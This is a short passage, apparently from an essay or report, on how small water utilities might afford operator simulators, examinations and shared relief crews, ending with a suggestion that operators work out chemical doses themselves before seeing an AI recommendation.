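Simulators and examinations are harder for a small utility to pay for on its own. A plant where the process is slow and the difficult part is choosing a dose wouldn't need a full copy of the control room. A desktop simulator that replays the plant's own records, including some with false readings, would probably be enough for most practice. Neighbouring utilities could share the software and an instructor. Each plant could also write its own tests for an outside examiner to approve, as the NRC allows, although a small state agency might struggle to find examiners who know the equipment.

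Sharing the operators themselves would save more money but be riskier. A reactor operator's licence covers one facility because knowledge of one plant does not fully transfer to another. A relief crew that served ten waterworks would know how to treat water but perhaps not which valve sticks or how rain affects the river. The crew could still be useful if each member worked a few shifts a year at every site. A utility that cannot arrange even this could use AI only to recommend doses, and have its operators work out each dose themselves before seeing the recommendation.
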